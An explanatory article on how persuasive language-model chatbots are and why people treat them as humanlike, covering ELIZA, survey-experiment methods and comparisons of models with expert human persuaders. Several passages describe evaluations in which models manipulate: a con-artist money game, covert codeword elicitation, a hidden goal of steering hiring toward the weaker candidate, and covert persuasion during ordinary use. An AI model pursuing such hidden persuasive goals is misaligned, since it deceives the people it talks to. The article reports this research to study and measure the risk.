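# How Persuasive Language Models Are, and Why People Treat Them as Humanlike Agents

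## What do persuasion and humanlike agency mean when the speaker is a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Researchers have studied how a conversation with a chatbot can persuade people, changing what they think and sometimes what they do. They have also studied anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. Many people who talk with chatbots come to regard them as wanting things, holding opinions or even having feelings.

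### How a chatbot comes to argue a position

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The chatbot's software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers feed the model an enormous body of writing and adjust its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions of that writing.

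A model with only this training continues text, which is not quite the same as answering people. It may, for example, follow a question with more questions. So developers add a second stage, post-training, which shapes how the model converses. They give it examples of good replies, collect ratings of its replies, and adjust it to make replies like the better-rated ones more probable. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), the resulting system draws on patterns in text and on users' preferences to put together whatever it predicts will sound natural and meet the user's needs. Developers can also post-train for other qualities, including persuasiveness, as Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

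The deployer, meaning whoever puts a model into service for others to use, has a cheaper tool called a system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of the user's first message. For example, a campaign group that supports a city's plan to charge drivers for entering its centre could rent access to a model and write a short system prompt telling it to argue for the charge, answer every objection and stay friendly. The model computes each reply from the whole text so far, including the system prompt, so these instructions can influence every reply. Users normally don't see them. An opposing group could rent the same model and have it argue against the charge. Developers train their models to refuse some instructions, but normally not requests to argue for a traffic policy.

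### Persuasion

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, describes persuasion as changing people's attitudes, beliefs and even actions through conversation alone. Those are different outcomes. Suppose a resident who drives to work spends ten minutes talking to the campaign's chatbot. Her attitude is how favourably she regards the charge, which researchers would typically ask her to rate from 0 to 100. Her beliefs are what she thinks is true about the charge, such as that it would shorten bus journeys. Her intention is what she plans to do about it, such as vote yes in a referendum, and her behaviour is what she does on the day.

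Any of these can change without the others changing. She may come to believe that the charge would shorten bus journeys but still oppose it because she thinks it is unfair to people who cannot afford to live near their work. Her attitude may rise from 30 to 45, a large change for one conversation, while she still plans to vote no. Or she may plan to vote yes and then stay at home. A change in attitudes therefore doesn't establish a change in votes, and someone who reads that a chatbot "persuaded" people needs to know which of the four the researchers measured.

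Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or bypassing their judgment, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. According to Simon, a persuader offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, while a manipulator deceives them instead. In most experiments, "persuasion" has a looser meaning. A questionnaire measures how much the resident changed her mind, but not whether the figures that changed it were accurate or invented.

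### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism, which Reinecke's *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist* describes as seeing a "mind in the machine", can also mean more than one thing. If the resident thinks the chatbot is determined to get the charge through, she attributes agency to it, meaning intentions, plans or opinions of its own. If she thinks a no vote would hurt its feelings, she attributes experience, meaning the capacity to feel or to be conscious. People can attribute either one without the other. Chess players readily believe that a chess program plans to trap their queen, but few of them suppose that it minds losing. Nearly everyone thinks a newborn baby has feelings, though nobody thinks it makes plans. Agency seems more important for persuasion, because a listener can defer to an opinion.

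When people attribute human traits to a language model, they also differ in how seriously they mean it. Someone who thanks a chatbot for its patience may be speaking *as if* it had a mind without holding any view on whether it does, much as a driver might swear at a car that won't start. Others believe it has one. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, had the job of chatting with LaMDA, a language model then in development, to detect discriminatory speech. Reinecke recounts that while doing this work, Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient and that Google was depriving it of its rights as an employee. Google denied this and later fired him.

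Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a language model and drew a conclusion about what such a system can be. Mistaking a model for a human being is a separate error, and a person can make it without holding any unusual opinion about machines. The resident, for example, might assume that a campaign volunteer is typing. A notice that she is talking to an AI would correct her, but it would not have changed Lemoine's mind, because he already knew LaMDA was an AI. It would also do little for a user who only speaks as if the model were a humanlike agent, because that user has made no error.

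### ELIZA

People did all of this, or appeared to, with ELIZA, a program far simpler than any language model. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built it between 1964 and 1966 and named it after Eliza Doolittle in *Pygmalion* because its users could teach it to speak better. ELIZA is the first documented case of people attributing understanding to a machine because of how it conversed.

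Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the program's mechanism in full, hoping that readers who understood it would stop being dazzled. He asked them to imagine a foreigner with a good ear but very little English who hears someone say "I am very unhappy these days". The foreigner understands only "I am". Wanting to seem sympathetic, he asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days, and the question makes sense even though he doesn't know what "unhappy" means. ELIZA worked in a similar way. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a fixed template, and put the pieces into a stock phrase. One template, for sentences in which "you" came somewhere before "me", took the words between the two and put them after "What makes you think I". "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you", and the template would have worked the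 same way with any other verb.

A few refinements made the output less mechanical. The program ranked keywords, and "everybody" could outrank "I" because people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind. It could then print a question asking who in particular. The program also stored altered copies of some of the user's earlier sentences containing the word "my". If it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or sometimes one of these stored sentences, which made it seem to be returning to a point it had been thinking about. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried at that time held about fifty keywords.

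The setting also made ELIZA more convincing. A file of rules, called a script, determined what sort of conversation ELIZA could hold. The famous DOCTOR script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to talk largely by turning their own statements back to them. A therapist is one of the few people who can hold a conversation while appearing to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the human speaker makes this assumption and also supplies the background knowledge, insight and reasoning that seem to lie behind the replies.

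This generosity has limits, but they are hard to reach. According to Weizenbaum, an odd reply may even improve the speaker's opinion of the partner, because the speaker invents a subtler interpretation to accommodate it. The speaker's image of the partner collapses only when these rationalizations become too massive or contradict each other. His later paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), applied the point to its own readers. It reprinted a sample conversation in which a young woman talks about her boyfriend and her parents, then observed that, apart from the program's last line, any continuity the reader had noticed in the conversation was illusory. Each of the program's other replies responded only to the sentence just before it.

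In 1966 Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many. The best-known incident comes from the 1967 paper. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to talk with it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Researchers at Stanford had a similar Doctor program. When a visiting computer scientist named Yershov typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home, the program printed a request to hear about his family. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, Yershov then confided his intimate worries about his wife and children to it while others looked on.

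Weizenbaum's view of these reactions became more negative over time. In 1967 he cited the secretary's request as evidence that the program kept up an illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024), he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became involved with the computer and "how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it". He now thought that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

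"Delusional" seems too strong for the evidence Weizenbaum gave. The secretary wanted privacy from her employer, and people who keep a diary want the same without believing that the diary understands them. Yershov knew that he was typing to a machine. The 1967 paper also says that first-time users of DOCTOR were told to play a role, a detail that later retellings tend to omit. They were to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, pretend that they were talking to one, and never step out of the part. If they did, the replies quickly got worse. Some of the confiding may therefore have been people playing the part they had agreed to play. The psychologist Sherry Turkle interviewed users and found that some worked to keep the illusion going while others tried to make the program produce as much nonsense as possible (discussed in Grand Text Auto, 2008). Both groups needed some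 grasp of how the program worked to succeed. Much of this looks like people speaking as if ELIZA understood them, though a smaller number did take it for a human being. It is hard to find a user in these reports who plainly held Lemoine's kind of belief.

Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, rejected the idea that users were deluded. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs his view from archives. He thought users were applying the ordinary rules of conversation, which require each party to treat the other as competent until shown otherwise and to make the best sense of whatever the other has just said. ELIZA did not follow these rules, so users did extra work, which left them more invested in the exchange. Garfinkel had seen something similar in earlier experiments, in which people put questions to an adviser who gave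 random yes or no answers, and were often more satisfied with the random answers.

None of this was a controlled study. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum had meant to run some, and that he built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret machines. His 1966 paper proposes experiments, including one that would tell subjects they were dealing with a machine and then ask what the conversation led them to believe about it, but he never ran them. Even the sample conversation is less reliable than it looks. Berry and Ciston compared the published text with a March 1965 version in the MIT archives and found that someone had tidied it, changing the parent the woman hopes to get along with from her father to her mother.

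Despite these doubts, fifty keywords and some templates were enough to make people respond to a program much as they respond to a person. This is now called the ELIZA effect, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1995 as a susceptibility to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols that computers put together. It is hard to argue that ELIZA really had a mind. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates the probability of consciousness in various systems under a range of theoretical stances. Starting from one in six, its estimate for ELIZA fell under every stance, to 0.03 at the highest. That result does not carry over to present-day language models, which work quite differently, but it does show that the impression of a mind can arise where there is almost certainly none, so the impression by itself is poor evidence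 of one.

### Why the speaker matters

Weizenbaum connected ELIZA's apparent understanding with persuasion in 1966. He wrote that important decisions increasingly depended on computer output, and that the people responsible had to judge how far to believe it. He thought ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", and added that "a certain danger lurks there".

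When the resident's neighbour recommends the congestion charge, she has a fair idea how much weight to give his opinion, because she knows whether he drives, whether he tends to be right about such things, and whether his brother works for the campaign. She may have no such knowledge about the campaign's chatbot, or have it wrong. She may suppose that it weighed the evidence and decided to support the charge, although the campaign group chose that conclusion before the conversation began. Or she may think of it as a neutral machine and overlook the group's interest in persuading her. Researchers study persuasion and anthropomorphism together because how far a person is persuaded usually depends on what that person takes the speaker to be, and people easily mistake what a language model is.

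## How is the persuasiveness of a language model measured?

Suppose the resident's rating of the congestion charge rises from 30 to 45 after she talks with the campaign's chatbot. The chatbot may have caused the whole rise, or part of it may have come from the survey, which made her think about the charge for longer than she ever had. Researchers can't observe what her rating would have been without the chatbot, so they compare a large group of people who talked with a chatbot to a similar group who did not. Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from such comparisons.

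### The standard experiment

Researchers usually measure persuasiveness with a survey experiment. They recruit people online, randomly assign them to different conversations, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models.

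Researchers first choose the issues. Many studies use only one or two, but Hackenburg and colleagues used 707 political issues, balanced between left and right, so that no single issue could dominate the result. For each issue, researchers write statements that people can agree or disagree with, such as "The city should charge drivers for entering the centre", and decide which side the model will argue.

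Participants then rate their agreement with the statements, often from 0 to 100. Researchers can use this first rating to have the model argue against each person's existing view. The rating also makes the final comparison more precise, because much of the variation in later ratings comes from people's initial views, and a statistical model can remove that part.

Next, software randomly assigns each participant to the treated group or the control group. With enough people, both groups will have about the same mix of ages, political parties and other characteristics, including those that nobody measured. This step is more difficult when some of the persuaders are human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders had to be online at the same time as the models while a web application assigned each persuadee on arrival. The researchers did not tell persuadees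 whether they were talking to a person or a model. They also did not ask persuadees to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones.

The treated group talks with a model instructed to persuade them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation could last from two to ten turns. Participants received their fee even if they stopped after two, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Some researchers instead have participants read a fixed text, called a static message. In an early example from 2024, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had people rate a claim, read a short argument for it by a model or a human writer, and rate the claim again. Static messages are easy to test, but they miss much of what a chatbot can do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, raised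 agreement by 2.94 points more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and its successor GPT-4.5 by 3.60 points more. For both models, the conversation was about 50% more persuasive than the message.

The control group has no persuasive conversation, but what it does instead varies between studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), it chatted about autumn. A neutral chat is a better control than no chat because researchers want the argument to be the only difference between the groups, and spending nine minutes typing to a friendly chatbot may itself affect someone's mood or patience.

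Everyone then rates the statements again, and some researchers collect ratings once more weeks later to see how much of the effect remains. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month after their first experiment. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a team led by Hause Lin found that about a third of the opinion shift remained after some weeks. Researchers also have to recontact the control group, because opinions can change in a month for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

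### Calculating the effect

The persuasive effect is the difference between two averages:

persuasive effect = mean outcome in the treated group − mean outcome in the control group

An invented example shows why the second average is needed. Researchers randomly assign 2,000 people in the resident's city, half to the campaign's chatbot and half to a chat about the weather. During the study, a newspaper publishes alarming figures on exhaust fumes near schools.

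| Group | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign's chatbot | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Weather chat (control) | 40 | 43 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is 52 − 43, or 9 points. Researchers who looked only at the treated group would report 12 points and overstate the effect by a third. They could also understate it. If the newspaper had instead reported that such charges ruin small shops, the treated group might have ended at 43 and the control group at 34. The treated group would then have risen by only 3 points, although the effect would still be 9.

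To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary:

standardized effect = persuasive effect ÷ SD

If the ratings in the example have an SD of 30, the standardized effect is 9 ÷ 30, or 0.30 SD. In a city where opinions cluster more tightly, with an SD of 15, the same 9 points would be 0.60 SD. So a larger standardized effect does not always mean that people changed their minds more.

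The same gain can sound larger as a percentage than in points. Suppose the campaign rewrites its system prompt and the effect rises from 9 points to 12 on a 100-point scale. That is a gain of 3 percentage points, or 33 percent, because 3 is a third of 9. Both figures are correct, but "a third more persuasive" sounds far more alarming than "3 points more". Hackenburg and colleagues reported that telling models to supply facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than a basic prompt did, which was a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

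A point on an attitude scale also differs from a percentage point of people. An average rise of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9, or that one person in ten moved by 90 and the rest didn't move. Velez and colleagues reported one result in several units. After a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, attitudes had moved by 0.36 SD, which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 percent of the scale's length. When the researchers sorted people into supporters and non-supporters of a payment of $1,500 a month, the share on the side the chatbot argued for was 21 percentage points higher than in the control group. The last figure sounds the largest because a small change in attitude can move someone from one group to the other if they were already close to the dividing line.

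### Which outcome to measure

Attitude scales are the most common outcome measure because they are cheap and detect small changes. Their weakness is that respondents face no consequences for their answers. For example, the resident can raise her rating by 15 points without paying more to drive to work.

Some studies measure how persuasive a text *seems*, which is a different question. A reader may admire an argument and remain unmoved, or think it feeble and find a week later that it has stuck. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, organized 192 debates about British politics among 13 students and nine versions of language models. Crowdworkers then read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater. The researchers turned 9,702 of these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater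 a strength such that

probability that readers prefer A to B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

All nine model versions ranked above every student. Readers agreed little with each other, scoring 0.188 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, though the researchers found the overall ranking stable. The study did not measure whether readers' views on immigration or welfare changed, so the ranking reflects how readers judged the debaters, which may not match the debaters' ability to change opinions.

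Donations and petitions are closer to the behaviour that people worry about. Researchers can give participants a small bonus and invite them to donate some of it to a charity, or show them a real petition and record who signs. Participants who act give up a little money or put their name on a public list. But they usually get the chance to donate or sign minutes after the conversation and on the same screen, which makes doing so much easier than it would be in everyday life.

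Votes are even harder to measure because ballots are secret. Researchers can ask people how they intend to vote and, in some places, check public records of who turned out, but they can't check whom anyone chose. The 21-point figure from Velez and colleagues can therefore be mistaken for a measure of actual votes. It came from survey answers, which they described as a hypothetical ballot, and they counted neutral answers as votes against.

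### What can distort the result

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapt a long-established set of checks from other sciences. Persuasion experiments can fail any of these checks. Researchers should ask whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the treatment caused the difference, whether the measure captures what it is meant to, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings.

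Participants may answer to please the researcher. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for basic income, and is then asked the same question about it again, can guess what the study is about. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who had the persuasive conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn did, a very large difference. This doesn't establish that anyone faked a change of mind, but it does mean that participants who wanted to please the researcher could tell which answer to give. Comparison with the control group doesn't remove this bias, because the control group heard no argument to go along with. Recontacting participants a month later helps somewhat, because they have less reason to keep up a polite answer, and so does using outcomes that cost them money.

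Dropout can make a chatbot look persuasive when it has changed nobody's mind. Suppose the chatbot annoys the charge's strongest opponents so much that 100 of the 1,000 people in the treated group close the window. If those 100 had an average rating of 5, losing them raises the group's average from 40 to almost 44, which looks like 4 points of persuasion. Researchers guard against this by checking whether the two groups lose different numbers or kinds of people. Paying the fee even to participants who cut the conversation short, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, should also keep some of the annoyed ones in the sample.

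Most participants are paid volunteers, many of them recruited through the research website Prolific. They may read more patiently than other people, or hold their opinions less firmly. Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters in three American states by email for their main experiment, in which the persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD. In a separate experiment on Prolific, a conversation about the same policy had an effect of 0.56 SD with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. The two experiments also differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to justify caution about applying Prolific results to an electorate. Participants are also paid to have a conversation that many of them would never have started, so these experiments measure how persuasive a model is once someone is talking to it.

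The choice of issue can affect the result as much as the choice of participants. Velez and colleagues picked basic income partly because few Americans have settled views on it, which should make their views easier to change. The same chatbot would probably have a smaller effect on views about abortion.

A chatbot will look weak if the sample is full of people who already agree with it, because their scores can't rise much further. Someone who rates their agreement with a claim at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, and someone who already counts as a supporter can't be counted as a new one. Researchers can avoid this ceiling effect by having the model argue against whatever each participant believes.

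Finally, researchers can analyse the same answers in many ways and may be tempted to report the most striking result. Kelly and colleagues add a principle on transparency and repeatability to the older checks. One common safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing the data and explain any later departures.

### A comparison of frontier models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) uses this design to rank models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The first experiment took place in August 2025 with 12,988 people from Prolific. Each chatbot argued either that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state college tuition, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Most of the control group watched a video unrelated to politics.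 Another group watched a campaign advertisement about immigration, which moved people less than any of the chatbots did. The median conversation lasted seven turns, in which the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot 614.

Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers recoded the answers as support or no support. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on immigration, at 22.4 percentage points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 20.9, GPT-4.1 at 19.0 and Grok 4 at 18.8. Effects on the minimum wage were smaller, at 15.9 points for Claude, 14.1 for Gemini, 12.7 for Grok and 11.7 for GPT-4.1. The average effect differed by almost 7 points between the two topics, while the best and worst models differed by only about 4 points on either topic. The topic and side predicted the result of a conversation better than the model did.

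The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on 6,157 people. Each chatbot argued against the participant's own view, so the results were no longer limited by people who already agreed with the chatbot and had little room to move further. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used an instruction to rely on information. The effects, in percentage points, were as follows.

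| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the ranking is stable, with Claude at the top, GPT and Gemini in the middle, and Grok at the bottom. Their figures support this for the average of the two prompts, but less well for either prompt alone. GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. The order in the first column therefore depends partly on giving both prompts equal weight, whereas a campaign that had tried both would use whichever worked better with its model.

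Some of the gaps between models are also small enough to be due to chance. For the minimum wage in the second experiment, each model's effect has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is the typical error from testing only a sample of people. Claude's 6-point lead over Grok is much larger than chance would normally produce, but chance could explain its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5.

Every model was also better at moving opponents towards these two policies than at moving supporters away from them. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a bias in the models, because participants' own views determined which side they heard. The two groups therefore contained different people, and opponents on Prolific may have been easier to persuade.

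### Tests without human persuadees

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and developers release new models every few months. Many developers therefore test persuasion automatically, with a second model in place of the human. This lets them run thousands of tests without exposing anyone to manipulation. They report some of the tests in system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that accompany new models. OpenAI's system cards from 2024 and 2025 described two such tests, both games. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist who tries to get another model to hand over money. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get another model to say a secret codeword without realizing that this is the aim.

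An attempt to persuade a simulated victim may succeed because the persuader is strong or because the victim is weak. The simulated victim has no money at stake and no embarrassment about changing its answer. Its resistance also depends on its instructions. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models gave way more easily when researchers had told them to be open-minded.

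Wachowiak and colleagues tested persuasion on both people and simulated persuadees. They gave a model a hidden goal, such as getting someone to hire the weaker of two candidates, and recorded how often it succeeded. It succeeded in 65.4 percent of conversations with people and 34.7 percent of simulated ones. The gap may not mean that simulations understate the danger, because the simulations covered more scenarios and used different models. Their success rates ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent, depending on the combination of scenario and model. Neither percentage measures the effect of persuasion, because some people counted as successes would have chosen the weaker candidate anyway.

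In other automated tests, a model or a program grades the argument. Robinson and colleagues had their debating platform pick a winner by formal rules, which ended a debate when one side conceded the opponent's opening claim or withdrew its own. The language models that had dominated the readers' ranking did substantially worse under these rules, while the students remained competitive. Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between fluency and strength of argument, but it could also reflect a difference in stubbornness, since a debater who never concedes cannot lose. Either way, the winner under the rules was often not the debater whom readers found persuasive. Wachowiak and colleagues report a similar problem with models that judge persuasiveness directly, citing earlier research that found their judgments differ significantly from people's.

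Models seem more reliable when they only describe a conversation and persuasion is measured from people's responses. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of their conversations for ten strategies, such as asking personal questions or urging the participant to act. A research assistant checked 100 of the conversations, and the two sets of ratings were positively correlated for all ten strategies, though more weakly for some, such as hedging. The researchers compared the ratings with how far each participant's attitude had moved. Calls to action were associated with the largest shifts, but this doesn't show that they caused the shifts, because a chatbot may urge someone to sign a petition after that person has already begun to change their mind.

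An automated test can give a developer early warning. If a new model wins far more often than the old one against the same simulated persuadee, the developer has good reason to test it on people. But a win rate against a model cannot be converted into points on an attitude scale, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that such games would rank models the same way human participants would.

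### Keeping track of the trials

Experiments on AI persuasion now appear so often that an ordinary review may be out of date by the time it is published. In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the first version of the AI Trials Observatory, a living systematic review. In a systematic review, researchers search for every study that meets stated criteria and often average the results. In a living review, they keep adding new trials after publication.

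The Observatory covers randomized trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs, which is narrower than persuasion as a whole. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that, across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD. They compare this with a 0.034 SD shift in attitudes to basic income when a chatbot covertly argued about it during ordinary use. Standardized effects allow that comparison, but the outcomes are still different. Whether the moon landing happened is a factual question, and a chatbot arguing that it did has the evidence on its side. The campaign's chatbot will argue for charging drivers regardless of the evidence, and whether a city should charge them is partly a question of fairness.

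## Are language models more persuasive than people?

Taken together, experiments up to early 2025 found little overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. In later tests, newer models were clearly more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, at least in typed conversations with strangers.

### Rough parity in the early experiments

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Huang and Wang averaged the results of experiments comparing AI, from artificial newscasters to live chat, with human communicators. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants in total. AI and people were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions.

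Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at language models. They searched for studies up to May 2025 and found seven eligible ones that compared a model directly with people, with 17,422 participants and twelve separate results. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data, ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so either the models or the people could have been slightly more persuasive.

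The twelve results varied much more than chance would explain, and they came from very different tests. Seven concerned a single written message, not a conversation. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. Two measured only how effective readers thought a message was. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that models did better compared with people in conversations than in single messages, but warn that twelve results are very few for separating the effect of the format from the effects of the model and topic.

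One of the seven studies shows how much the results could depend on the set-up. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent also saw the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

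Without these details, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human opponent. When GPT-4 had them, participants' odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent's side were 81 percent higher than in ordinary debates between two people, with an interval from 26 to 161 percent. Since equally persuasive debaters would have odds of 1 to 1, odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive about 64 percent of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81), leaving ties aside. The same details did not clearly make human opponents more persuasive.

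Part of GPT-4's advantage was that participants in every other condition moved away from their opponent's view on average, perhaps because they had spent the debate arguing against it. But GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so it might have been more persuasive without that limit.

Most people in such experiments also had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid both sides in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the option they had been assigned to argue for, which was sometimes the wrong one.

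Quiz takers chose the option their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5 percent of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 percent of the time with a human, a difference of 7.6 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). Some would have chosen that option anyway, so it is more informative to compare them with people who took the quiz alone, who got 70.2 percent right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy less in both directions, to 78.0 and 62.4 percent.

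Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, while the humans' effectiveness did not change. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude followed its later advice less often, which suggests that they had learned to distrust it. They could learn to do so because some people know the answers to trivia questions. A resident hearing arguments about a congestion charge has fewer chances to notice when a chatbot is wrong. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues found no clear overall difference in persuasiveness between DeepSeek v3 and the human persuaders from the first experiment.

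### Tests against skilled persuaders

A campaign would not hire people at random, so a model that out-persuades ordinary volunteers, even paid ones, hasn't been shown to be able to replace campaign staff. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with models or human persuaders. In the first three experiments, the conversations covered ten British policy proposals and had a median length of 14 minutes. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

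The researchers recruited four kinds of human persuader. The first group was 132 laypeople from Prolific, much like the persuaders in earlier studies. The second was talented amateurs. To find them, the researchers held a three-week, four-round tournament in which 1,154 laypeople competed to persuade a separate pool of participants. They invited about the top tenth to face the models, and 87 took part.

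The third group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policies they expected to argue best, and every other group had to argue the same ones. The fourth group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who approach strangers and ask for support. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

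All three skilled groups competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned an average bonus of £8 to £8.50 per conversation, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
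| Tournament-selected laypeople | £24 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, calculated by adding a group's effect to the AI's lead over that group. The debaters beat the random laypeople by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by a larger margin. Experience alone seems to have mattered little in this format, since the canvassers did no better than amateurs who had come through a three-week tournament.

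The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among persuadees who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person, depending on the human group. The AI's lead was smaller among persuadees who knew more about the issue and among those who already leaned towards the policy, perhaps because their support had less room to increase.

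A few people could have been more persuasive than the AI even if their group's average was lower. The researchers therefore estimated each person's effect separately, counting the debaters who later received coaching twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. This method pulls each estimate towards the group's average because results over a dozen or so conversations depend partly on luck. It would also make an exceptional persuader look less exceptional. Without the adjustment, three estimates were higher than the AI's by a margin that would normally count as significant, but about 16 would be expected by chance in a set that large. The data therefore show no sign of a person who could beat the AI, though they can't rule one out.

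The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50 percent more factual claims per conversation.

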